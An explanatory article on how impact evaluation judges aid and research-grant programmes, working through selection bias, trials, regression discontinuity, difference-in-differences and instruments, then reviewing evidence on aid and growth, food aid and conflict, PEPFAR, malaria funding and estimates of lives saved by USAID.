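# Do large aid and grant programmes produce measurable results? The evidence, and what it means for AI safety research grants

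## What does it mean to say that a funding programme worked?

Impact evaluation is the study of what a programme changed. Governments, development banks and foundations use it to judge spending on clinics and cash payments in poor countries, courses for the unemployed, grants to scientists and, more recently, grants for AI safety research. Much of its method comes from medical trials and from arguments in the 1970s and 1980s over job-training schemes in the United States. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), a handbook on evaluation for civil servants, separates three questions: how well staff delivered a programme, what difference it made, and whether the difference was worth the money. A health ministry can open every clinic on schedule without anyone getting healthier, so good delivery doesn't show that a programme made a difference. When people argue over whether aid or research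 funding "works", they are mostly arguing about the difference it made, which is hard to observe.

### Counterfactuals and treatment effects

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people, places or projects without the funding. The treatment effect is the difference between what happened with the funding and the counterfactual. The average treatment effect is the average of this difference over everyone the programme could reach, and it is what most studies try to estimate, according to the World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation*. Economists express the effect using two "potential outcomes" for each person. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) applies this notation to a training course. Y(1) is what a person would earn after taking the course, Y(0) is what the same person would earn without it, and the effect is Y(1)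 − Y(0). Each person either takes the course or does not, so evaluators can observe only one of the two outcomes and have to find a credible substitute for the other.

A person's past is an unreliable guide to what would have happened to them without a programme. *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a standard World Bank textbook, illustrates this with the training course. A trainee's income may rise afterwards because the economy picked up, or because someone determined enough to enrol would have found better work anyway. People also often sign up for training after an unusually bad year, a pattern economists call the Ashenfelter dip, and part of the later rise is then recovery from that year.

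A hypothetical research fund receives 400 applications and funds the 100 that reviewers score highest. Over the next three years, 60% of the funded applicants publish, compared with 30% of the rejected ones. In the three years before the competition, 50% of the funded applicants had published. The fund can truthfully say that its grantees publish more than they did before, and at twice the rate of rejected applicants.

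Neither statement measures the effect of the grants. The reviewers' job was to find the applicants most likely to succeed, and if they did it well, the winners would have published more than the losers even without the grants. This error is called selection bias, and it arises when those who get money would have done better or worse than the others anyway. One way to reduce it is to compare only applicants whom the reviewers could barely tell apart. Suppose 10 of the 20 lowest-ranked winners (81st to 100th) published, or 50%, and 9 of the 20 highest-ranked losers (101st to 120th) did, or 45%. The gap would then fall from 30 percentage points to 5.

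Suppose for the moment that 5 points is the true effect for every grantee. Then 55 of the 100 winners would have published anyway, and the raw gap splits into two parts:

60 − 30 = (60 − 55) + (55 − 30)

The grants account for 5 points and selection for the other 25. The fund's 100 grants produced 5 extra publishing scientists, although a reader of its announcement might have credited the fund with 30 or 60.

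Real selection bias can be worse than this, and can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Imbens and Xu revisit a 1986 demonstration by the economist Robert LaLonde. The US National Supported Work programme gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners and high-school dropouts, and assigned places at random. LaLonde's comparison of the trained group with the control group put the gain in 1978 earnings at about $851 for women and $886 for men. LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an evaluator without a trial would have had to do. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 for the men in the two surveys. Even after the standard statistical adjustments of the day, many of the estimates were large and negative, as if the training had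 made people poorer.

Later work has softened the verdict somewhat. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba kept only the survey respondents who resembled the trainees and came close to the trial's result. Imbens and Xu conclude that methods without randomisation can sometimes match a trial. But they also ran placebo tests on the same data, estimating the training's effect on earnings from before it began, which has to be zero, and the tests mostly failed. So an adjusted comparison may be close to the right number without there being good grounds to trust it, and an evaluator with no trial to check against would not know whether it was close.

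### Four designs

Most of the credible evidence on aid and grants comes from four study designs, which differ in how they estimate what would have happened without the programme.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the programme, so the groups differ only by luck and by the programme. The fund would draw 100 of the 400 applicants at random. With no grants at all, 145 of the applicants would have published (the 55 winners plus 90 of the rejected), or 36%. If a grant adds 5 points for anyone who gets it, about 41% of the lottery's winners would publish, against 36% of its losers. This gap is much less impressive than the one between 60% and 30%, but it measures the effect of the grant. The key assumption is that the losers' results show what would have happened to the winners without the programme. It fails when the programme reaches the losers too, which evaluators call contamination.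 For example, a winner might buy a microscope and lend it to a colleague who lost the draw.

The remaining designs are quasi-experiments, studies that use a rule, a cutoff or an accident in place of deliberate randomisation. A regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff score, such as the 81st to 100th applicants and the 101st to 120th when the top 100 are funded. Those who fall just short are called near-miss applicants. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this design to study proposals to the US National Institutes of Health in *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*. The design relies on the assumption that applicants on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike apart from the funding. That assumption fails if a programme officer moves a favourite from 101st place to 100th, because the cutoff then separates applicants by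 something other than a small difference in score.

A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in funded cases with the change in unfunded ones. The share of winners who published rose from 50% before the competition to 60% after it. Suppose the share of rejected applicants who published rose from 25% to 30%, perhaps because new journals opened. Subtracting this 5-point rise from the winners' 10-point rise leaves 5 points for the grant. The method's great attraction is that it works even when the winners start out better. But it relies on "parallel trends", which *A primer on optimal transport for causal inference with observational data* (2025) explains to mean that the change in the unfunded group has to capture everything that moved the funded group's results over the period, except the funding itself. This assumption fails if reviewers are good at spotting rising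 careers, because their picks would have pulled away from the rest even without the grant. The whole divergence would then be counted as an effect of the grant.

An instrumental variable is something that shifts funding and affects the result only through that funding. Suppose the fund assigns its 400 applications at random to two panels of reviewers, a generous one that funds 35% of its applications and a strict one that funds 15%. Later, 38% of the generous panel's applicants publish, against 37% of the strict panel's. A 20-point difference in the chance of a grant came with a 1-point difference in publishing, and 1 divided by 0.20 again gives an effect of 5 points per grant. But if the generous reviewers also write more helpful comments, some of the extra papers may be due to the comments, and it would be wrong to attribute them all to the money. The same primer warns that valid instruments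 are hard to find and that their validity is hard to test. Researchers on aid have looked for them in donors' rules. *Does Foreign Aid Spur Recipient Countries' Growth* (Belsie, 2016) describes one candidate, an income threshold at the World Bank's fund for poor countries. Once a country crosses it, aid as a share of national income falls by an average of 59%. However, a country may cross the threshold after a run of good years, and growth may well slow after such a run whatever donors do.

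### What to count

All of these calculations took publishing as the result, which is a debatable choice. Evaluators distinguish inputs (money, staff, equipment) from outputs and outcomes. An output is what a project delivers, such as a bed net or a paper. An outcome is the change the funder wanted, such as fewer deaths or safer systems. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) notes that the team doing the work can control its outputs. Outcomes also depend on other people. A family has to sleep under the net, and another scientist has to read the paper and use it. This is one reason funders' reports list so many outputs. A study can accurately measure a programme's effect on outputs without measuring its effect on outcomes.

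Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the grant. Under the OECD's definition, a result also counts as additional if it is larger or better than it would otherwise have been, arrives sooner, or reaches different people. The usual threat to additionality is displacement, where a result only replaces one that another funder, person or project would have produced. The UK Government's *Green Book* (2026), the companion manual on appraising proposals, gives the example of a subsidy that draws businesses into one district from neighbouring ones. In research, displacement might occur when laboratories race to publish the same findings. If two of the fund's five extra papers report findings that a rival laboratory was a few months from publishing, science as a whole has gained three papers and got the findings of the other two a few months early.

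A programme can also have spillovers, which are effects on people it did not fund. For example, a funded team might release a dataset that fifty other teams use. Spillovers like this make the programme more valuable but harder to evaluate. If rejected applicants use the dataset to publish, the gap between them and the funded applicants narrows, and comparing the two groups understates the programme's effect. Other spillovers make the comparison overstate it. If funded applicants hire the rejected applicants' best assistants, the gap widens partly because the rejected applicants do worse.

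The average effect of a programme also differs from its marginal effect, which is the effect of the last grant it made or the next one it might make. The comparison at the cutoff measures only the marginal effect, so applying the 5 points to the applicants ranked 1st to 80th is an assumption. If their projects were ambitious and impossible without the money, the effect on them might have been 15 points, and the average over all 100 grants would be 13. If they were so strong that another funder would have stepped in, the effect on them would be zero and the average would be 1. The cutoff comparison is useful to a board deciding whether to fund twenty more people, but a board deciding whether to close the fund needs the average, which the comparison does not provide. Economists also apply the idea of marginal effects to money. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, an article on US biomedical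 grants, treats marginal returns as the extra output from each additional dollar to the same investigator.

If a grant raises everyone's chance of publishing by 5 percentage points, about 150 of the 400 applicants will publish whether the funder chooses the best 100 or chooses 100 at random. Picking likely successes increases the total only if the money helps those projects more than it would help the others. Review scores usually measure how promising an applicant is, which is separate from how much they need this particular grant.

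The last question is whether the effect was worth the cost. If each of the 100 grants was $50,000, the programme cost $5 million. That is about $83,000 for each of the 60 grantees who published, but $1 million for each of the five who published because of the grant. Whether $1 million is too much depends on what the papers are worth, which no estimate of the effect can settle. The UK Government recommends cost-benefit analysis, which values both costs and benefits in money. Where the main benefits are hard to price, it recommends cost-effectiveness analysis, which values only the costs in money and compares how much each option delivers for its cost. A programme with a real effect can still be poor value if the same money would have done more elsewhere, and one with a tiny effect can be good value if it costs almost nothing.

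### Fungibility

Money is fungible. If a donor pays for clinics, the government that receives them can move its own health budget to something else. A blog post from the LSE (2020) gives the example of a donor who builds a school. The government responds by investing less in education in that community, so total education spending there may not change. A flawless trial of the school could show how schools affect children, but it would not show what the aid achieved, because the aid in effect paid for whatever the government did with the money it saved.

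Researchers disagree about how much aid displaces governments' own spending. Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that for each dollar of health aid to governments in developing countries, those governments cut their own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, reports both this range and the challenge to it. The range implies that a dollar of aid could change total health spending by anything from a 57-cent increase to a 14-cent decrease. Rajaie Batniji and Eran Bendavid reanalysed the data and found the result unstable because a few outliers drove it. Nicolas Van de Sijpe pointed out in *Is foreign aid fungible* that some aid, such as the salaries of foreign advisers, never passes through the recipient's budget. A researcher who counts it as aid received and sees no matching rise in public spending will wrongly conclude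 that the government cut its own contribution. After separating the two kinds of aid, Van de Sijpe found little displacement in either health or education. Defenders of the original estimate have since responded with data from more countries and years.

Selection bias also affects the evidence on fungibility. AidData's *How does foreign aid change public spending in a country* points out that donors often choose places where the government has little capacity to spend, so high aid and low public spending would go together even if governments never moved money in response to aid. Moving the money is not obviously harmful either. A ministry that shifts its own funds to schools once donors have taken over the clinics may be budgeting sensibly, and *Should we worry about fungibility of health aid*, a blog post on the *Lancet* estimate, doubts that there is a problem to solve. But fungibility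 does make the results of the project a donor nominally funds an unreliable measure of the aid's effect. Laboratories can shift money in the same way, by requesting a grant for a project they were going to do anyway and spending the freed money on another.

### "No detectable effect" and "no effect"

The near-cutoff comparison found a gap of 5 points, but it had only 20 applicants on each side. Ten of the funded applicants published and nine of the unfunded ones did, so the whole estimated effect comes from one scientist. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that the data do not rule out, of −26 to +36 points. An evaluator would have to report that the grants had "no statistically significant effect", which a newspaper might well shorten to "grants don't work".

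Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a true effect of 5 points, this study's power is about 6%, so it was almost certain to find no significant effect whether or not the grants worked. With so few applicants, only a gap of about 30 points or more would count as significant, so any significant result would overstate a true 5-point effect at least sixfold. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* warns that small samples can lead evaluators to miss a real effect or report one that does not exist, and tells them to calculate power when deciding how much data to collect.

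A trial can miss a real effect because it enrolled too few patients. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the investigators had calculated that they needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they cared about. They found no significant difference and declared the treatments equally effective, but their data were compatible with a gap in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. The paper also discusses 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after a heart attack. Only five showed a significant benefit on their own, but all 24 together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Doctors had been slow to see the treatment's value because most of the individual trials looked like failures.

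A large enough study can provide evidence that a programme has little or no effect. If the fund had compared many thousands of applicants and found an interval from −1 to +1 points, it would have good reason to believe that its grants have almost no effect on publishing. How much a result like this counts against a programme depends on whether the interval still contains an effect worth paying for. A board that would be content with 5 points learns almost nothing from an interval of −26 to +36, and has no more reason to close the fund than before the study.

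## Has foreign aid made poor countries grow faster?

Economic growth is the most ambitious result anyone claims for foreign aid, and one of the hardest to check. Donors tend to give more to countries in trouble, so simply comparing growth in countries that get more and less aid can make aid look harmful, much as LaLonde's survey comparisons made job training look harmful. Economists have been trying to measure the effect for decades, and their estimates range from no effect to a fairly large one.

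### The Marshall Plan

Defenders of aid often start with the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. Between 1948 and 1952, the United States transferred about $130 billion (in 2010 dollars) to 17 countries, around 5% of American GDP in 1948. Italy, the third-largest recipient, got an average of 2.3% of its GDP a year for five years (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2023, *Reconstruction Aid, Public Infrastructure, and Economic Development*). Many poor countries have since received more aid relative to the size of their economies. Europe recovered, but the historian Alan Milward argued in 1984 that the recovery was well under way before the plan began.

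In an influential 1993 study, Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen called the Marshall Plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning aid given on condition that the government reforms its economic policies. They argued that the money eased some shortages, but that the plan mattered more because it changed the environment in which European governments made policy. Eichengreen and three colleagues had already found that countries with large amounts of Marshall aid recovered significantly faster than other industrial countries. They concluded that investment, imports and repairs to infrastructure explained little of the difference, and credited most of it to financial stability and freer markets. If that is right, the plan is a poor precedent for sending money without the reforms. But the argument rests on comparing a small number of countries that differed in many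 other ways.

Bianchi and Giorcelli compared Italian provinces instead. They digitised the records of all 14,912 reconstruction projects that the plan financed in Italy. Officials may have favoured provinces with better prospects, so Bianchi and Giorcelli used Allied bombing from later in the war as an instrument for reconstruction money. Before Italy surrendered in September 1943, the Allies had mostly bombed factories and cities, and the tonnage that fell on a province was correlated with 16 of 22 measures of its prewar economy. Later in the war, Allied aircraft were supporting armies advancing up the peninsula, and they hit roads, railways and troops wherever the front was. An extra 1,681 tons of these later bombs (one standard deviation) was associated with about 22% more reconstruction money.

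In provinces with more of this money, output of the major crops rose by an additional 10 to 20%. The number of farm workers fell by 21% relative to other provinces, tractor use rose fourfold, and industry and services took on the workers who left farming. The gains appeared only after the first aid-funded infrastructure was complete, close to ten years after the first air raids, which suggests that they were not simply a recovery from the bombing. Production of perishable fruit tripled while production of tree nuts, which keep well, did not detectably change, as one would expect if faster transport caused the gains.

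The study is good evidence that the new roads and railways helped the provinces that got them, but weaker evidence about aid in general. The most heavily bombed fifth of provinces spent 80% of their grants on new infrastructure, while the least bombed fifth spent 98% on restoring what had been there, so the destruction may have made the aid more productive. Heavily bombed provinces also got less food and medicine, and their total aid was not clearly larger. Bianchi and Giorcelli adjust for this, but they still come closer to comparing infrastructure with food and medicine than to comparing aid with no aid. Some of the gain may also be displacement, if farmers with a new railway took customers from farmers in the next province. A comparison within Italy also cannot measure effects the plan had on the whole country, including those of the policy changes that DeLong and Eichengreen thought most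 important.

### The cross-country regressions

For poor countries, economists mostly turned to regressions that relate growth in dozens of countries to the aid they received, while adjusting for things like starting income. In 2000 Craig Burnside and David Dollar published the most influential of these. They allowed the effect of aid to depend on a country's economic policies, which in simplified form means estimating

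growth = a + b × aid + c × (aid × policy) + other factors

Here b is the effect of a unit of aid in a country with a policy score of zero, and c is how much that effect rises with each point of the score. Burnside and Dollar found that aid raised growth, but only where policies were good. This suggested that donors should send their money to well-run countries.

William Easterly, Ross Levine and David Roodman repeated the analysis in 2004 with a larger, updated dataset, and the finding did not hold. Estimates of c are sensitive to changes in the data because they depend heavily on the few countries that combined a lot of aid with unusually good or bad policies. In 2008 Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian reported that they did not find any robust effect of aid on growth.

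The later null results, which seem to undercut the early, optimistic one, have problems too, as *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack and colleagues, 2016) explains in its review of the dispute. Many of these studies used a country's population, or its political ties to donors, as an instrument for aid. Small countries get more aid per person, and donors favour their former colonies. But a country's size can affect its growth in other ways, as can the institutions a colonial power left behind. If the instrument is invalid, the estimate could be wrong in either direction, so a finding of "no effect" is no more trustworthy than a positive one.

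In *Counting Chickens When They Hatch* (2004, revised and published in 2012), Michael Clemens and colleagues argued that part of the problem with earlier studies was that they paid too little attention to how long different kinds of aid take to affect growth. A new road might raise output within a few years, whereas a primary school could take decades. Emergency food aid arrives when an economy is collapsing, so comparing aid and growth in the same years makes it look as if the aid caused the collapse. Clemens and colleagues reanalysed the data from the three most influential studies, dropping the doubtful instrumental variables and relating growth to aid from the previous period. Extra aid worth 1% of GDP was then associated with 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more growth a year, and the effect turned negative only when aid exceeded roughly 15% of GDP.

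Comparing growth with aid from earlier years avoids the bias that arises when a slump attracts aid in the same year. The results can still be biased if donors foresee a recovery, or if a country's reforms attract aid but its economy would have grown anyway. Later studies have not settled the question. To isolate the effect of aid, Eric Werker and colleagues used the fact that Muslim countries get more aid when oil is expensive. They found a small, marginally significant effect on growth in yearly data and none in four-year averages. Axel Dreher and Sarah Langlotz instead used party divisions within donor governments and found no significant effect. However, a review by Channing Arndt and colleagues concluded that the large majority of studies since 2008 had found positive effects, especially over longer periods.

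### The income threshold

Galiani and colleagues used an income threshold as their instrument. The International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's fund for poor countries, has rationed money by this threshold since 1987. It started at $580 per person and had reached $1,175 by 2010, and the Bank adjusts it only for inflation. Crossing the threshold does not in itself change a country's economy, so the fall in aid that follows might serve as a natural experiment.

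The study covers 35 countries that crossed the threshold from below between 1987 and 2010, and divides those years into eight three-year periods. IDA usually waits until a country has stayed above the threshold for three years before cutting its lending. When a country crosses in one period, its aid therefore falls in the next, and the researchers measure its growth in the one after that.

IDA's aid fell by about 92% as a share of national income. IDA supplied only about 9% of these countries' aid, but other donors treated the crossing as a signal and cut their aid too. The 59% fall in total aid is relative to what a country would otherwise have received, after adjusting for its income, its population and the period. The unadjusted average fell much less, from 8.5% of national income before the drop to 7.4% after it.

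The growth estimate is one difference divided by another, as it was with the generous and strict panels of reviewers. Having crossed the threshold lowered growth by about 2.4 percentage points a year, and it lowered the logarithm of the aid share by 0.876 (which is the fall of nearly 60%):

−2.4 ÷ −0.876 ≈ 2.7

A one-unit rise in the logarithm of aid therefore adds about 2.7 percentage points to annual growth. Aid averaged 9% of national income when countries crossed the threshold, so an extra percentage point is an increase of about 11%, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth (0.11 × 2.7). The headline figure of 0.35 comes from a closely related version of the calculation.

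The estimate assumes that crossing the line affects growth only through aid. That would be wrong if countries crossed during a temporary run of good luck, such as a copper boom. Galiani and colleagues checked this by adding each country's earlier growth to the model, and the estimate stayed sizeable. They also predicted when each country would cross, using a combination of other developing countries whose incomes had followed a similar path. A copper boom at home should not affect the predicted date, although a worldwide boom might. Using the predicted dates gave a similar estimate, even though they fell in a different period from the real ones for 10 of the 35 countries.

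Other checks found no problems either, though most are null results from only 35 countries and so are only mildly reassuring. Crossing the income threshold had no significant effect on inflation, civil liberties or the World Bank's ratings of government policy. Countries did not bunch just under the threshold, as they might have if governments were understating incomes to keep their aid. The estimate would still include the effects of any change in how trading partners or commercial lenders treated countries at about the same income.

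The estimate of the threshold's effect also comes from only 21 of the 35 countries, because the other fourteen crossed so late that the study could not observe their growth after the cut in aid. Dropping those fourteen raises the estimate. China and Kiribati are both among the 21 and count about equally. Because the main analysis uses the logarithm of aid, halving a tiny aid budget counts as much as halving a huge one. Without logarithms, the estimated effect is larger, at 0.57 points, but only marginally significant.

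Galiani and colleagues estimate that the countries in the sample had about $2 of capital for every $1 of yearly output. At that ratio, aid equal to 1% of national income would raise growth by at most about 0.5 points, even if governments invested all of it. The estimated effect of 0.35 points is therefore plausible if most of the aid was invested. The study finds that investment rose by 0.54 points for each point of aid, but that estimate is generally not significant. Some of the alternative specifications imply growth effects of around 0.6 points, which is above the maximum and suggests that the method can overestimate the effect.

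My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it treated 0.35 as a constant of nature.

The sample consists of countries that had grown enough to cross the line, and aid may have worked better there than in countries that stayed below it. The study also measures the effect of a fall in aid, which could hurt growth more than an equal rise would help it. It covers only the few years after the cut, so it doesn't measure the long-run effect of aid.

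### Food aid and conflict

A quasi-experiment can also have flaws that are hard to see, as a dispute over American food aid shows. In *Aiding Conflict*, Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian asked whether food aid fuels civil wars. The US government used to buy wheat after good harvests to support the price, and it shipped some of the surplus abroad the following year. So Nunn and Qian used the size of the previous American harvest as the source of variation in aid. They compared countries that received American wheat in most years with countries that rarely did, using data on 125 countries over 36 years. In the published version, an extra 1,000 tonnes of wheat raised the chance of conflict in a given year by 0.3 percentage points.

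The design seems persuasive because American harvests should have nothing to do with African wars, but its parallel trends assumption fails. In *Revisiting the Effect of Food Aid on Conflict*, Christian and Barrett (2017) noticed that American wheat production and conflict had both risen and then fallen over the period, and that conflict had risen and fallen much more among the regular recipients of food aid.

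Christian and Barrett tested the explanation against changes in farm policy. Congress began to loosen the link between harvests and government wheat purchases in 1985 and cut it in 1996. If surplus wheat was driving the result, the relationship should have been strong before 1985 and faded after 1996. But it was about as strong after 1996 as before 1985, and between those dates it was negative and statistically insignificant. They also shuffled the aid at random among countries within each year, and the method still almost always found that aid increased conflict. In simulations with similar trends, the method could find this even when they had constructed the data so that food aid prevented conflict.

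A later version of the paper, *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation* (2022), which appeared in the *Economic Journal* in 2024, sets out the algebra. Suppose that food aid has no effect on conflict and that harvests have no effect on food aid, but that donors send α extra units of aid for each extra unit of conflict. Suppose also that harvests and conflict happen to rise together, so that a one-unit larger harvest goes with c more conflict. Because aid follows conflict, the same harvest also goes with αc more aid. The instrumental-variable estimate divides the first number by the second:

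c ÷ αc = 1/α

The estimate should be zero, but it is instead the inverse of the donors' response to conflict. The harvest still passes the usual test of a strong instrument because it is correlated with aid.

The 36 years of data may contain only one or two separate episodes, because big harvests tended to follow big harvests and violent years came in clusters. Two such slow cycles can easily line up by chance. This does not show that food aid is harmless, and another team that rechecked the original result with a different statistical method found it robust. But that check did not address the shared trends, and the evidence from the change in farm policy is hard to reconcile with Nunn and Qian's explanation.

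The same worry applies to growth studies that rely on one worldwide series, such as the oil price in Werker and colleagues' work. It is weaker for the income threshold, because countries crossed it at different times over two decades, and a single worldwide cycle would be unlikely to produce the same pattern.

### The micro-macro paradox

Evaluators often find that individual aid projects succeed, but economists struggle to detect any effect of aid on whole economies. In the 1980s the economist Paul Mosley named this the micro-macro paradox. Several explanations are possible, and they have very different implications for whether aid is worth giving.

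The most important explanation may be that growth is extremely noisy. Suppose that extra aid worth 1% of national income adds 0.2 percentage points to growth, that aid typically varies by 2% of national income, and that growth typically varies by 4 percentage points for many reasons. Aid then accounts for only 1% of the variation in growth. Even if donors had allocated aid at random, a study would need nearly 800 independent observations for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With the 247 observations that Galiani and colleagues had, the chance would be about one in three.

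An effect of that size would still be worth having. If spending 1% of national income on aid raises that year's growth by 0.2 points, each dollar adds 20 cents to yearly income for as long as the gain lasts, which repays the aid if it lasts five years. A regression that cannot distinguish 0.2 points from zero therefore provides little evidence on whether aid is a good investment.

Bad data make the effect even harder to find. China and some other donors mostly do not report their aid, official statistics count a dollar of cheap lending the same as a dollar of grants, and many poor countries measure their national income badly. Random errors in the aid figures push the estimated effect towards zero. Galiani and colleagues found a sign of this when they ran ordinary regressions on periods closer and closer to the threshold, where the real changes in aid were large compared with the errors.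 The estimated effect rose by more than half, though they acknowledge that it would also have risen if aid works better in countries near the threshold.

Other explanations imply that the weak country-level results are closer to the truth than the project evaluations. Aid is fungible, so it may pay for a project the government would have funded anyway and free the government's money for something else. A successful project can also do harm elsewhere, for instance by hiring away a ministry's best staff. Large inflows of foreign money can push up the currency and hurt exporters, which economists call Dutch disease. An evaluation that looks only at the project would miss all of these effects.

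Finally, much aid was never meant to raise growth, or at least not soon. Donors have sometimes given aid to reward political allies, and Dreher and colleagues have found that such aid may be less effective. Jonathan Temple and Nicolas Van de Sijpe found that aid raises a country's total consumption, which can make people better off without speeding up growth. The clearest case is health aid. A vaccination campaign that saves young children increases the population immediately but increases output only when those children start work, so a successful campaign can lower income per person for years.

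## Has health aid saved lives, and what did the cuts of 2025 show?

Health aid is easier to evaluate than aid meant to raise growth. A programme that hands out HIV drugs or mosquito nets targets one disease, usually with a treatment that medical trials have already shown to work. Evaluators still have to find out whether the aid got the treatment to people who would otherwise have gone without it, and whether fewer people died as a result. Deaths can fall within a few years, and one disease may account for a large share of them. Around 2000, malaria killed about 694,000 children a year in sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a quarter of all deaths under the age of five, according to *The US President’s Malaria Initiative and under-5 child mortality in sub-Saharan Africa* (Jakubowski, Stearns and colleagues, 2017). Halving malaria deaths would therefore cut child mortality by more than a tenth. Researchers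 can also check intermediate steps, such as whether more children are sleeping under nets, because if they aren't, nets can't explain a fall in child deaths.

### HIV treatment

In 2003 the United States launched the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which concentrated on 15 "focus" countries. It pays for testing, prevention and antiretroviral drugs, which keep people with HIV alive for as long as they take them. Eran Bendavid and colleagues compared adult deaths from 1998 to 2008 in nine African focus countries with those in 18 other African countries. They used the Demographic and Health Surveys, in which interviewers ask women whether their brothers and sisters are alive and, if not, when they died. Researchers can use the answers to estimate past death rates in countries that register few deaths.

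In 2003 the two groups were almost level, with 8.3 deaths per 1,000 adults in the focus countries and 8.5 in the others. By 2008 the rates were 4.1 and 6.9. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives

(8.3 − 4.1) − (8.5 − 6.9) = 2.6

fewer deaths a year per 1,000 adults. The rates for 2008 come from only a handful of countries, however, because most of the surveys took place earlier. Bendavid and colleagues' main estimate is more cautious. It covers the whole period from 2004 to 2008, including the years when the programme was still growing, and adjusts for HIV prevalence, national income, other health aid and the quality of government. It puts an adult's odds of dying in a given year 16% lower because of PEPFAR, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 28%.

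Hein, Bagenda and Luo (2020), in *The President’s Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief and adult mortality*, rebuilt the dataset and got nearly the same result. An earlier study, *Is there an association between PEPFAR funding and improvement in national health indicators in Africa?* (Duber, Coates and colleagues, 2010), had compared national statistics for 2000 and 2006 and found no significant difference in adult mortality between focus countries and the rest. To find out why, Hein and colleagues applied Bendavid's method to those years and found that the odds of death were 13% lower, with an interval from 25% lower to 1% higher. The shorter period hardly changed the estimate, but it left too few deaths for the result to be significant. The two studies also used different data and somewhat different countries, and the replication could not establish which difference mattered most.

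The main threat to Bendavid's result is that American officials did not choose the focus countries at random. In the same data, adults were less likely to die in countries with more effective governments. A government that was improving quickly might have attracted PEPFAR and also saved lives in other ways. The study also left out Botswana and South Africa, two focus countries with very high HIV rates, because it lacked suitable data. This could have biased the estimate in either direction. But the comparison countries received HIV aid too (an average of $25 million each in 2008, against $241 million in the focus countries), which would make PEPFAR look less effective than it was. Bendavid and colleagues also found that districts of Tanzania and Rwanda with more PEPFAR activity had lower adult mortality, which differences between national governments cannot explain. Hein and colleagues could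 not get the data to check this district-level finding.

Later studies cover more countries and years. Gaumer, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the impact of the president’s emergency plan for AIDS relief*, used difference-in-differences models on 157 countries, 90 of them recipients. *The economic impact of deaths averted in PEPFAR countries* (2026) follows death rates to 2022 and finds that they fell faster in recipient countries, with both groups reaching about 8.4 deaths per 1,000 people by 2020. Successful treatment would produce this pattern, but so would an AIDS epidemic that was about to peak anyway when PEPFAR arrived. That explanation fits the countries Bendavid studied less well, because the two groups in that study had nearly the same death rate in 2003.

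### Malaria

The President's Malaria Initiative, which began work in 2006, pays for treated nets, indoor spraying with insecticide, tests and drugs. Jakubowski and colleagues compared 19 African countries that received its money with 13 that did not, using survey records on 2.1 million children between 1995 and 2014. The programme was associated with a 16% lower risk of death before the age of five (95% interval 4% to 26%), equivalent to a fall from 28.9 to 24.3 deaths a year per 1,000 children.

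Several checks support the result. Before the programme started, child mortality was falling at the same rate in both groups of countries. The estimated reduction in mortality was a statistically insignificant 7% in a country's first year and 27% by its fourth, as one would expect if nets and sprayers took time to reach people. Excluding deaths in the first month of life, which depend more on care around birth, raised the overall estimate to 21%. Officials also had not simply picked the countries with the most malaria. Ethiopia and Zimbabwe had fairly little and got the programme, while Cameroon and Burkina Faso had a great deal and did not. Ye and Duah (2019), in *The President’s Malaria Initiative contributed to reducing malaria burden in sub-Saharan Africa*, matched similar countries and also concluded that the programme had helped.

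The size of the effect is harder to explain. The programme raised the share of people sleeping under treated nets by about 8 percentage points and the share living in sprayed homes by about 7. An observational study in Kenya had linked a 60-point rise in net use to 44% fewer child deaths. Jakubowski and colleagues applied that ratio to both nets and spraying, added a little for better drugs, and could account for a 12.5% fall in deaths. But trials have found nets cut child deaths by only about a fifth. At that rate, protecting another 15% of people would cut deaths by about 3%, or somewhat more because not everyone in the trials used a net.

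Preventive drugs for pregnant women and health spending that the American money freed up may explain some of the rest. Changes unrelated to the programme may also have contributed, including governments' own malaria spending, for which the researchers had no reliable figures. The true effect could also be near the bottom of the 4% to 26% range, in which case nets and spraying would explain most of it.

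### The estimate of 91.8 million lives

PEPFAR and the malaria programme both relied heavily on the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which managed about $35 billion in 2024. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze most foreign aid, and in March it announced that it was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. That July, Daniella Medeiros Cavalcanti and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the most influential estimate of how many lives USAID had saved. They estimated that it prevented 91.8 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, including 30.4 million among children under five.

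The study covers 133 low- and middle-income countries and uses a fixed-effects Poisson model, a standard tool for analysing rates. In simplified form:

log(death rate) = country constant + effect of funding band + other factors

The country constant accounts for whatever stays the same about a country, such as its geography. The model then tests whether death rates were lower in years when a country received more USAID money per person. Cavalcanti and colleagues sorted the funding into four bands. Compared with the lowest band (under $1.97 per person a year), death rates were 6%, 9% and 15% lower in the next three, the last of which started at $7.10. Among children under five, mortality was 32% lower in the top band than in the lowest.

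To turn these percentages into lives, the researchers used the model to predict how many people would have died in each country and year without USAID funding. For a country in the top band with 85,000 deaths in a year, the prediction would be 100,000, so the estimate is that USAID saved 15,000 people. Adding up all 133 countries over 21 years gives the 91.8 million, or about 4.4 million a year. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur, economists at a Washington think tank, had used separate estimates for individual programmes and arrived at about 3.3 million a year, with a range of 2.3 to 5.6 million.

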